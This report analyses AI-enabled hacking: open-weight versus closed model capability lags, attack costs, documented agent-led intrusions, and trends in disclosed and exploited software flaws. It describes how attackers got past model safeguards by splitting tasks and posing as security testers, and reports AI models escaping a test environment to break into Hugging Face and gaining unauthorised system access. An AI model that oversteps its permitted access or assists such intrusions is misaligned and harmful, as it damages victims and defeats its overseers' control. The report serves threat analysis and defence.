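The choice of dates can matter as much as the choice of test. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, two months after Mythos Preview went to selected firms. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, but published its weights only in November. The possible lags, in months, are:

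| Counting from | To Kimi K3.1 Pro's launch | To the release of its weights (30 November at the latest) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 6.6 | up to 7.8 |
| Mythos 5 | 4.5 | up to 5.7 |

Measuring the lag from Mythos Preview is right only if that model was already at least as good at hacking as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The published comparison does not include Mythos Preview, but Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as only modestly better than it. For attackers who want to remove a model's safeguards or run it unmonitored, the relevant date is when its weights are released.

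Estimates made when a strong open-weight model comes out also tend to understate the lag. Suppose closed models reach one level of ability in January and a slightly higher one in February. An open-weight model reaches the January level in May, and the next good one passes the February level in September. An evaluator in May would report a lag of four months, but the lag for the slightly higher level turns out to be seven.

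A model's measured ability also depends on how much effort the evaluator puts into bringing it out, for example by letting the model use more tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes). In Lyptus's study, raising the limit from two million tokens to ten million increased GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the pace found in the study. If an open-weight model gained as much, using five times as many tokens could more than make up for a lag of 5.7 months. It might gain less, because AISI finds that recent models benefit most from high token limits.

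How well a model hacks also depends on the prompts and software around it. AISI did not tune its setup for the open-weight models it tested in July, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. Attackers can keep improving their setup for years after the weights come out. But developers have a reason to make their models look good. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but on a private software test CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

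The comparison also leaves out the closed models' outer safeguards. CAISI and AISI switched these off to measure the models' full ability, which ordinary customers can't do. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, but none of ten exploit-writing tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, unmodified, refused nothing in AISI's tests. An open-weight model may therefore be the first to provide a hacking ability to attackers whom closed models would refuse.

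*Who Does Withholding Delay?* distinguishes three quantities: the lag between release dates, the time a skilled attacker needs to get an adequate substitute by any route, and the time until actual attacks. Attackers who find a way around a closed model's safeguards could start before any open-weight model catches up, but those who have to rent hardware, learn to run the open-weight model and choose targets could start months after it does, as the users of Babuk's leaked code did after the leak.

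### From months to ability

A lag in months says little about how much weaker the open-weight model is, because that depends on how fast closed models are improving. If the frontier's time horizon doubles every D months, then L months ago it was smaller by a factor of 2^(L/D). An open-weight model with a lag of L months has that earlier horizon today:

> Open-weight time horizon = frontier time horizon × 2^(−L/D)

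Suppose the best closed model has a time horizon of ten hours, and time horizons double every 4.7 months. If open-weight models lag by 5.5 months (the middle of AISI's range for July 2026), the best open-weight model has a time horizon of 10 × 2^(−5.5/4.7), or about 4.4 hours.

The lag can shorten even as open-weight models fall further behind in ability. The middle of AISI's range for the lag in 2025 was eight months. If closed models' time horizon was already doubling every 4.7 months, open-weight models then had 31% of the frontier's horizon and have since risen to 44%. But if it was doubling only every eight months, as AISI estimated in November 2025, they had 50% and have since fallen to 44%.

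The formula also assumes steady growth, which the April 2026 jump interrupted. If the frontier jumps seven months ahead of its trend, open-weight models must make up those seven months as well as their usual lag. In the example, they would have about 16% of the frontier's horizon instead of 44% until they made a similar jump. Kimi K3's results in July fit this pattern.

### Does distillation explain the catching up?

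Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, could shorten the time openly downloadable models take to match the best closed ones at hacking. The new model learns to imitate finished answers, so its developer can skip some of the work of discovering how to produce them.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, a closed model, to improve Kimi K3. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips covered by US export controls. If both allegations are true, it will be hard to tell how much of Kimi K3's progress came from copying and how much from computing power.

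The article suggests that distillation could also explain why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly at hacking. Moonshot may have trained the model mostly on Claude's answers about subjects other than hacking, such as general knowledge and programming. This is plausible because a closed model that refuses to help with hacking supplies few examples to copy.

There is little evidence for this, though. GLM-5.2 showed the opposite pattern in CAISI's tests, lagging less at hacking than overall. Kimi K3.1 Pro also matched Mythos 5 on simulated networks only three months after Kimi K3 came out, so any weakness that distillation left there did not last long.

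If distillation does matter, restricting the release of closed models should lengthen the lag from first demonstration, because competitors can't easily copy a model that only a few trusted customers can use. There are still too few models to check whether it does.

### What a run costs

Open-weight models are often harder to control and cheaper to run. A full attempt at The Last Ones, using 100 million tokens, cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. At advertised prices, it would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI did not run the open-weight models through their developers' own services, so the real costs may differ.

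A low price per token doesn't help if the model can't complete a necessary step. V4-Pro was by far the cheapest of these models, but it made the least progress in The Last Ones.

Faisal reports that a successful run with Kimi K3.1 Pro costs about $42, but an attacker would also pay for the failed runs. If those cost the same, each success would cost $140 at three successes in ten attempts, and $420 at one in ten. Failed runs may well cost more, because the model keeps working until its budget runs out. Even so, these are small sums for an attack of more than 20 steps.

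Low costs also make unreliable models more useful. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding and the attempts are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will succeed. Failed attempts cost only money in a simulated network, but in a real one, any of them could alert the defenders, who might then block the way in.

### What simulated networks leave out

The Last Ones contains a path that its designers built for the attacker to find. The model starts inside the network, which nobody is defending, and actions that would set off alarms carry no penalty. UK AISI and CAISI therefore conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone tells it to and gives it initial access.

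The newer ranges remove some of these simplifications. Both versions of Doing Life have antivirus software, and in the advanced one the model has to break in from outside. But they still have a planted path, and they lack human or automated defenders and the cloud services that many companies use. Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests now need active defenders, but note that such tests cost much more and depend on the defenders' skill.

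These omissions make all models look more capable than they would be against a well-run company. How the omissions affect the lag is less clear, because open-weight and closed models face the same simplified test. GLM-5.2 was further behind in a long attack than on short tasks, so its lag might be longer still against defenders who react. Against a company with unpatched software and nobody watching the alerts, the simulated results may be reasonably accurate.

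Real networks could in one respect be easier to hack than simulated ones, because an agent may be able to continue from an earlier break-in that the company only partly cleaned up. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model save time and money by using progress that a different model had left behind on the same practice system.

Zero Energy is the closest of these tests to a properly secured network, because even its designers knew of no way to break in. OpenAI's best models can compromise it, but Kimi K3.1 Pro failed in all 12 attempts. According to Faisal, AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

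## How soon did attackers start using AI agents, and how common is it now?

Attackers were using AI agents against real companies and governments by September 2025, about seven months before any model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, on its own. Weaker models were enough because the attackers could pick poorly defended targets and step in at difficult moments. Public reports since then describe four more attackers, apparently unrelated, whose agents carried out most of a break-in. Most people who misuse AI for hacking still use it mainly to prepare attacks, and nobody knows what share of all intrusions are led by agents.

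### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the earliest well-documented case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. A handful of the attacks succeeded.

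The group connected Anthropic's agent Claude Code to ordinary open-source security software. An operator entered a target, and the group's own program split the attack into small tasks for several copies of the model. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. People approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take.

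Anthropic estimates from the pace and volume of requests that the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. The human share could be even smaller if measured by time. In one example, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes, about 3–4% of the total time, reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Although the operator decided whether to go ahead, the campaign counts as agent-led because the agent chose most of the steps between approvals.

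The agent also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders can't easily check the account because Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces for other investigators to look for. Anthropic could also see only what passed through its own service. September 2025 is also only the first known date. In June 2025, Anthropic identified a criminal who used Claude during break-ins, but a person directed that work throughout.

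### From one group to several

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five more hacking operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It found no connection between them. In three of the five, agents worked on several victims at once for hours or days with little supervision:

- Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all of this work.
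- A Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel-booking companies stole access keys from an AI vendor, then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The criminal wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and never got it.
- A French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and got into at least 14.

People were more closely involved in the other two operations. One was run by a Russian espionage group that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, security companies' existing name for a state-backed group. An operator chose each target, but agents automatically rebuilt the group's malware whenever a security product detected it. The group also had the DarkSword iPhone exploits.

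The fifth operation involved Chinese-speaking hackers, two of them undergraduates. Their agents searched around the clock for unknown flaws in network equipment and found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The operators themselves took part in the break-ins.

Anthropic concludes that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker it investigated. One reason is that anyone can now download free programs, such as PentAGI, that do much of what GTG-1002's custom software did. As with Mirai's source code, newcomers don't have to build the system themselves. But Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, and says they are not typical of misuse, so they show that several kinds of attackers can work this way without showing how many do.

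Google Threat Intelligence Group has described a similar change. Its November 2025 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs, which is still far less than an agent running the whole break-in. The February 2026 edition reported that in late 2025 AI had mainly made attackers more productive at reconnaissance, deceiving people and writing malware.

The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a suspected Chinese group that had used two agent programs against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents mapped systems and looked for flaws, but Google did not report a successful break-in. Google also found a zero-day exploit that it believes criminals developed with AI for a mass attack. It alerted the software's vendor and may have prevented the attack, which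 has no confirmed victims.

According to CyberInsider, Google reported in September that a criminal had used several agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours.

### JadePuffer and the missing operator

On 1 July 2026, the cloud-security company Sysdig reported what it considers the first ransomware attack that a language model ran from beginning to end. According to *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), the attacker entered through a known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications, and then attacked a separate company database server. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals along with other databases, and left a ransom note.

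Sysdig never saw the model, so its evidence comes from the attacker's behaviour. The attack code was full of notes explaining the purpose of each step, which people rarely write in commands they will use once. When a login failed, the attacker sent a correct fix with several parts 31 seconds later. The attacker also reacted to ordinary text planted on the target in ways that required understanding what it said. A person pasting in AI-written code could have produced the explanatory notes, but would have struggled to match the speed over more than 600 separate pieces of code.

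It is less clear how much a person did beforehand. Sysdig doesn't know what instructions the agent had, or where it got the password for the database server. If the operator supplied the password, the agent didn't find its own way into the most important target. The planted text suggests that the Langflow machine was a decoy, which would make the database server the only real victim. Brandefense (2026) points out that the case rests on one company's report, without confirmation from a government agency or other independent authority.

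The extortion attempt was incompetent. The agent never saved the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a well-known example from developer documentation. It is also a working address, and Sysdig can't tell whether the operator controls it or the model reproduced it from its training data.

The operator soon improved the method. Clark (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that by 20 July the operator had returned to the same Langflow machine with custom ransomware aimed at AI models and their training data. The new program stored its key so that the operator could recover it. When the first attempt to deliver the ransomware failed, the agent developed a workaround in under five and a half minutes.

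### Attacks in which a person stayed in charge

The scale of an attack is a poor sign of how autonomous the AI was. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write tools and plan each stage, and got in by trying common passwords on devices without multi-factor authentication.

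This looks like AI-assisted hacking. The attacker ran the tools and couldn't adapt when the AI's plans failed. Against patched or well-configured systems, the attacker usually gave up and moved to an easier target. Amazon could see this in unusual detail because the attacker left plans, notes and victims' data on a publicly accessible server.

An attack on a group of British schools is harder to classify. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools*, published by the security company Bitdefender in November 2026, attributes it to an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group. After breaching one school, the attacker used ordinary Windows tools to reach others.

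The best evidence of an agent is the timing. When a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten the whole command. Someone writing by hand would normally need longer for a rewrite. Moving on to a new task took minutes, about as long as a person would need to read the results and decide what to do. Baciu infers that a person chose the tasks and a model handled the retries.

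Bitdefender could not examine the attacker's computer, so it doesn't know which model the attacker used or whether a person was copying commands and results back and forth. If a person chose each task, the attack was not agent-led, even if the model wrote most of the commands.

The table summarises the cases with known victims:

| Date | Attacker | Model | Outcome | What people did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
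| September 2025 | GTG-1002, Chinese state-sponsored group | Claude | About 30 targets, a handful breached | Chose targets and approved key steps | Anthropic |
| January–February 2026 | Russian-speaking individual or small group | At least two commercial models | Over 600 firewalls breached | Ran the attack with AI-written plans and tools | AWS |
| Spring 2026 | French-speaking activist | Claude | 42 targets, at least 14 breached | Set goals and reviewed results | Anthropic |
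| December 2025–August 2026 | ShinyHunters affiliates | Claude | Many companies breached, including one with about 200 affected customers | Set goals and demanded payment | Anthropic |
| December 2025–August 2026 | Russian-speaking criminal | Claude | One AI vendor breached, about 30 AI companies attacked | Chose targets and supervised part of the work | Anthropic |
| December 2025–August 2026 | Russian espionage group | Claude | Over 20 targets, emails taken from at least eight | Made each targeting decision | Anthropic |
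| December 2025–August 2026 | Chinese-speaking group | Claude | About 50 targets, at least three breached | Took part in break-ins | Anthropic |
| By 1 July 2026 | JadePuffer | Unknown | One company's databases destroyed | Unknown | Clark |
| September 2026 | 3AM affiliate | Unknown | Several British schools reached | Probably chose each task | Baciu |

Five of these attackers probably carried out agent-led intrusions: GTG-1002, the activist, the ShinyHunters affiliates, the criminal who attacked AI companies, and JadePuffer. The ShinyHunters affiliates count as one attacker because Anthropic considers them part of the same operation. On this count, agent-led intrusion went from first hostile use to repeated use in at most 11 months, but the number of known attackers had not reached ten, the threshold in the sample forecast question. Each case depends on a single company's account.

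In July 2026, Microsoft independently described the same method of stealing data and delivering malware through hotel Wi-Fi that Anthropic reported in the Russian espionage operation. This supports that part of Anthropic's account, but not its estimate of how much the AI did.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Claude models also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, according to its *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

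The Hugging Face breach is best treated as a demonstration, because no attacker was using the models against a victim. It is stronger evidence of ability than success on a cyber range, because Hugging Face's network wasn't designed for an agent to break into. But adding it to the table would wrongly suggest that another criminal or spy had adopted agents.

The distinction affects how forecasting questions resolve. The Hugging Face breach would count as a yes for a question about whether "an AI agent will break into a company", but not for one about attackers' use of agents.

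### From the laboratory to the first victim

To measure how long attackers take to adopt an ability, a forecaster has to match a demonstration with an attack at roughly the same level. The dates allow a rough estimate for two levels.

At the lower level, an agent finds and exploits flaws while a person approves the main steps. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2024 as early evidence that AI was making this work cheaper. GTG-1002's campaign followed in mid-September 2025. The delay was between 8 and 21 months, depending on which date in 2024 is used as the start.

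At the higher level, a model carries out a complete ransomware attack. Piracy Monitor's *Anthropic AI attacked by autonomous AI platform* lists a New York University announcement of 28 August 2025 that language models could do this autonomously. Sysdig published the JadePuffer case on 1 July 2026. The attack came before the report, so the delay was at most 307 days, provided that JadePuffer worked without a person's help.

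| Ability | Demonstration | First known hostile use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws, with a person approving the main steps | 2024 | Mid-September 2025 | 8–21 months |
| Running a complete ransomware attack | 28 August 2025 | By 1 July 2026 | At most 10 months |

The delay may have been shorter for the harder task, but the ranges overlap, and two cases are too few to establish a trend. The demonstrations also may not have caused the attacks, because attackers still needed good enough models and software to connect them to hacking tools. But at least one attacker was following the research. The AI-written plans that Amazon found referred to academic work on hacking agents.

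For the strongest models, only a minimum delay can be estimated so far. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in April 2026, and Anthropic found no hackers misusing its Mythos-class models in the cases it disrupted up to August. That suggests a delay of more than four months for those models, though restricted access or extra safeguards may have lengthened it. Anthropic's finding does not rule out attacks with another developer's model.

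Counts for recent months will also be too low, because investigators need time to publish. GTG-1002's campaign became public about two months after Anthropic detected it, and Bitdefender published its findings on the school attack 51 days after the retries it timed. Some cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report could have been up to nine months old. A count made in December 2026 will miss some of the autumn's intrusions.

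### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) has the best data on ordinary misuse. It analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches what each account did to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques.

Most accounts used AI for preparation, with 560 (67%) working on malware and 65% trying to disguise files or code. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means going from one computer to others inside a victim's network.

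The 54 are not a count of agent-led intrusions, because some of those users may only have asked for advice, and an agent that stole data from the first computer it reached would not be counted. The choice of tool doesn't show which intrusions were agent-led either. About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, which can act as an agent, but many used it as a coding tool to write malware.

ATT&CK has no category for an agent that plans an attack and links the steps together, so GTG-1002, the best-known agent-led campaign, looks fairly ordinary when classified this way. It used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers and fewer than some low-risk ones.

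Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. GTG-1002 scored 100. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

With 832 accounts, a rise this large is very unlikely to be chance, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it. For example, suppose 600 low-risk and 600 higher-risk attackers were active in each half-year. In the first half, Anthropic gathered enough detail to include 300 low-risk and 150 higher-risk attackers in its sample, so 33% of the sample was higher-risk. If it included 300 low-risk and 384 higher-risk attackers in the second half, the higher-risk share would rise to 56% without any change in the attackers.

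In that example, Anthropic would have to become more than twice as good at documenting higher-risk attackers without getting any better at documenting low-risk ones. A change that uneven seems unlikely to explain the whole rise. The techniques also shifted as expected. Use of AI to look for accounts inside a victim's system rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%.

Anthropic reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. This small difference fits the idea that AI makes up for missing expertise, though it doesn't show that the less skilled attackers succeeded as often.

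Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report found that under 2.5% of AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. This does not necessarily conflict with Anthropic's warnings, because Anthropic's 6.5% is the share of accounts that used AI for lateral movement, not a share of actions. An account that did so once among dozens of other actions still counts fully towards the 6.5%. Lateral movement made up only 0.7% of the 13,873 actions that Guru and colleagues recorded.

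Agent-led attacks can also use common techniques. GTG-1002 relied on standard security tools, and JadePuffer exploited flaws that had been public for a year or more. Verizon's figure suggests that attackers rarely used AI to do anything unusual, but it doesn't show whether a person or an agent was in control.

Verizon's report includes some of Anthropic's results, so agreement between the two sources is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent samples would be.

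### What one provider cannot see

Anthropic's sample covers only Claude users whom it caught and who left enough evidence to analyse. The 832 accounts are a subset of those it banned for malicious hacking, and the study doesn't give the size of the full group. The sample therefore can't show what share of attackers use AI, or what share of intrusions involve it.

Attackers can also divide their work between services, as the attacker Amazon investigated did, so that each provider sees only part of the attack. If they use an open-weight model, there may be no provider monitoring them. None of the reports in the table identifies an open-weight model, but JadePuffer and the 3AM affiliate could have used one.

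Stolen access keys create another blind spot, because the activity appears under the name of a legitimate customer. The French-speaking activist used only stolen keys for a month, and a ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks. Anthropic eventually noticed both, but it can't know how many similar cases it missed.

Companies that investigate break-ins, such as Sysdig and Bitdefender, can study what attackers did to their targets but not the AI model they used or the instructions they gave it. The strongest evidence would combine the AI provider's records with the victim's, but public reports seldom include both.

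Bitdefender's experience is one of the few hints about how common these attacks are outside a single provider's records. The company analysed about 700,000 security incidents for a 2025 study, yet it describes the school attack as the first hybrid case of its kind it has investigated. This suggests that such attacks were still rare among its cases in late 2026, although it could have mistaken earlier ones for human work.

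### Will agents remain a niche tool?

Zhuo and colleagues expect AI agents to transform hacking, but they also explain why this might not happen. A successful intrusion often requires reliability, stealth and discipline, while agents are unpredictable and make mistakes. Attackers may not want to trust them where one error can expose an operation, so agents could perform well in experiments but remain a niche tool.

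Several cases support this view. GTG-1002 breached only a handful of its about 30 targets and had to check the agent's claims. JadePuffer's agent discarded the key that the ransom depended on. According to Anthropic, people still usually choose the targets, review the results and turn stolen data into money, and some of the most serious breaches came from operations where a person directed every step.

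Zhuo and colleagues reply that attackers don't need a reliable tool if it is cheap enough. Phishing kits and exploit frameworks were also unreliable at first, but criminals profited by using them at scale. Automating even part of an attack can change its economics.

Suppose successfully hacking a small company earns a criminal $2,000. Each attempt takes a skilled hacker $2,000 worth of time and succeeds one time in four. The average attempt brings in $500 and loses $1,500, so the hacker leaves small companies alone. An agent costs $50 per attempt, which is within the range for a run on a simulated network, and succeeds only one time in 20. The average attempt still brings in $100, for a $50 profit.

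The result depends on the cost of a failed attempt. If each failure also forces the criminal to spend $60 replacing servers or accounts that defenders have blocked, the criminal loses an average of $7 per attempt. For a spy agency, being noticed could be far more damaging. Attackers who use stolen access keys, however, pay almost nothing to run the agent.

Agents should therefore appeal first to attackers who can tolerate many failures, such as criminals looking for any weak target. Spies who need to stay hidden in one network have more reason to keep a person in control. Known cases fit this only partly. The first known user was a state-sponsored group, but it attacked about 30 organisations at once.

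Zhuo and colleagues wrote in February 2026, before most of the cases became public. Later evidence favours their reply on one point, because several unrelated attackers adopted agents while the agents were still making obvious mistakes. JadePuffer's operator also needed only weeks to correct the problem with the key. But agents could still be a niche tool, since only five attackers are known to have used them and all five could be early adopters whom few others will follow.

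## Has AI already changed how many flaws are exploited, and how fast?

AI sharply increased the number of software flaws that companies disclosed in 2026, but the number that attackers exploited grew much less. Attackers seem to be exploiting more flaws in the first month after disclosure, though the available data can't show whether AI is the reason.

### Project Glasswing and the surge in disclosures

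On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws in their own products and in open-source software. The 12 launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and Cisco, are all headquartered in the United States. IBM joined in May, and on 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations.

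Mosk estimates the effect of access using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in disclosures at firms that got the model with the change at firms that didn't. For example, if firms with access go from 30 disclosures a month to 90 while the others go from 10 to 15, disclosures triple in the first group and grow by half in the second. The estimated effect of access is then a doubling, because 3 divided by 1.5 is 2. This estimate is right only if disclosures in both groups would have grown at the same rate without the model.

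Mosk uses two comparison groups because each has a weakness:

- The main group consists of 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic's terms bar them from all its models, so none could have joined the project. But they are mostly much smaller than the Glasswing firms, they follow different disclosure rules, and investigators notice attacks on their products later.
- The second group consists of 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. Investigators notice attacks on their products about as quickly as attacks on Glasswing products. Some of them may have gained access in June, so this comparison ends in May. Anthropic also gave the model to more than 40 unnamed organisations at the launch, which could include some of the 26.

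The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or 36 extra flaws per firm per month on a starting average of 29. The increase was largest for flaws that could do the most damage. The rise was about 40% relative to the 26 large firms, and the evidence for it is weaker.

The two main groups had followed similar trends before the launch, and a test using a false launch date one year earlier showed no effect. But Chinese firms also couldn't use Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. When Mosk allows for a separate change starting that month, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview falls from 120% to about 63%. At the firms with access to Mythos Preview, published finds by their own security teams rose from about 4 per firm per month to 32, which is the clearest sign that these firms were finding new flaws themselves.

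Disclosures also rose elsewhere. Epoch AI (2026) tracks serious flaws reported by 21 major companies and open-source projects. Before Mythos Preview was announced, the most these organisations had reported in a month was about 490. They reported about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Across all organisations and severity levels, Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 17,223 disclosures in November 2026, up from 3,009 a year earlier.

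The number of reported flaws rose faster than forecasters expected. According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026), FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, raised its 2026 forecast to about 66,000 flaws. Epoch AI's monthly counts add up to about 106,000 by the end of November.

AI probably isn't responsible for all of this. Epoch AI notes that people have also become more interested in looking for flaws. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* finds that growth in disclosures had already sped up in October 2022, and that only 24 of the 100 largest issuers of CVE numbers had recently accelerated.

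### Did attackers use the extra flaws?

The share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, or about two thirds of the earlier 1.4%. Compared with the 26 large firms, the one-month fall is not statistically significant, but the share exploited within three months fell by about two thirds from 1.9%. Mosk calls the decline suggestive because there are only 13 Glasswing firms.

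The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall even if they exploit just as many. Before the launch, the Glasswing firms together disclosed about 340 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of these within three months, or 1.9%. In April and May, the firms disclosed about 675 a month. If attackers still exploited 6.5 of each month's flaws, the share would drop to 1.0%.

This is close to what happened. Mosk found about 6.5 exploited flaws a month both before and after the launch, and no measurable change relative to the 26 large firms. Dilution halves the share in this example, but the share fell by an estimated two thirds. The difference could be due to chance or a real decline in attacks.

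The count is imprecise because it includes only flaws published by the end of May. At 6.5 a month, about 13 exploited flaws fall in the two months after the launch. If the true two-month average were 13, chance alone would produce a count of nine or fewer, or 17 or more, about one time in three. A doubling to 26 would be easy to see, but a rise or fall of a quarter would be hard to distinguish from chance.

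Mosk therefore concludes that the data rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change. The published standard errors imply the following ranges for the change in the number of exploited flaws, relative to the 26 large firms:

| Flaws exploited | Best estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Within one month | +11% | −54% to +164% |
| Within two months | −20% | −61% to +63% |
| Within three months | −34% | −68% to +38% |
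| By publication day | −29% | −73% to +84% |
| After publication day, within three months | −20% | −78% to +191% |

The conclusion holds for attacks within two or three months, but not for attacks within one month or for n-day attacks, where the number could have more than doubled. The n-day exception matters because one would expect AI to help with these attacks first, since attackers can use each patch to find the flaw.

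The decline in the zero-day share is also ambiguous. The share of Glasswing flaws already under attack at publication fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms, but the number of zero-days, about four a month, did not measurably change. The share could have fallen because Glasswing firms were finding flaws before attackers did, or because AI models were adding many flaws to the total. Companies learn about many zero-days only because somebody detects an attack, whereas a flaw that an AI model finds by reading code usually has no attackers yet, so adding many such flaws lowers the share automatically.

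Mosk found that the extra flaws scored as high as earlier ones in EPSS, a system that predicts the chance that a flaw will be exploited in the next 30 days, so they did not look unusually harmless. But early scores depend a lot on the type of flaw and whether exploit code exists, so they may show how dangerous a flaw looks rather than how much attackers want to use it.

Public exploit code increased by about two thirds relative to the 26 large firms, roughly in proportion to disclosures. Relative to Chinese firms, it rose less than disclosures did. Some of the increase may not be usable code. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-written exploits now commonly appear for well-known flaws, and that the most common reason VulnCheck's reviewers reject a code repository is that it contains no exploit. Mosk's dates are based partly on when such repositories were created.

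### Exploited flaws across all software

Difference-in-differences removes any change that both groups share. If AI had helped attackers exploit twice as many flaws in every company's products, Mosk's method would have shown no effect. Catalogs covering all vendors are better for detecting a general rise in exploitation, although they can't separate AI from other causes.

VulnCheck listed 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, calculates that this was 10% more than in the previous six months, while disclosures rose by 45%. Cisco's security researchers at Talos also found that disclosures grew faster than exploitation. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that disclosures rose 105% from a year earlier, while additions to CISA's catalog of exploited flaws rose 37%.

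Google found a much larger rise in exploitation. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, which is a rise from 10.6 to 17.6 a month. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, puts the growth at almost 100%, perhaps because that figure is relative to the same eight months of 2025.

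| Source of exploitation count | Periods compared | Disclosed flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026 and second half of 2025 | +45% | +10% |
| CISA, as analysed by Talos | 2026 and a year earlier | +105% | +37% |
| Google | January–August 2026 and the 2025 average | +79% (from Epoch AI's counts) | +67% |

All three counts rose, but more slowly than disclosures. They differ partly because the organisations look for different things. CISA concentrates on flaws that matter to US government networks, while a third of VulnCheck's new entries involved software for managing websites.

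VulnCheck's modest total also hides a change in timing. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) sorts newly listed flaws by the delay between publication and the first evidence of exploitation:

| First evidence of exploitation | 2025, average per half-year | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By publication day | 127 | 114 |
| 1–31 days after publication | 40 | 75 |
| More than 31 days after publication | 274 | 304 |

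The number of flaws that attackers first exploited in the month after publication nearly doubled, while the number already under attack at publication fell slightly. Google also attributes the increase it reports to attackers quickly turning disclosed flaws into working attacks, rather than to a surge in new zero-days. This agreement makes it more likely that fast n-day exploitation really increased, although the two organisations may rely on some of the same incident reports.

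There is no sign that attackers prefer flaws discovered by AI. Garrity matched 1,061 such flaws to VulnCheck's catalog and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws in that half-year. Many of these flaws were new, so the figure will probably rise.

### Did AI cut exploitation from months to hours?

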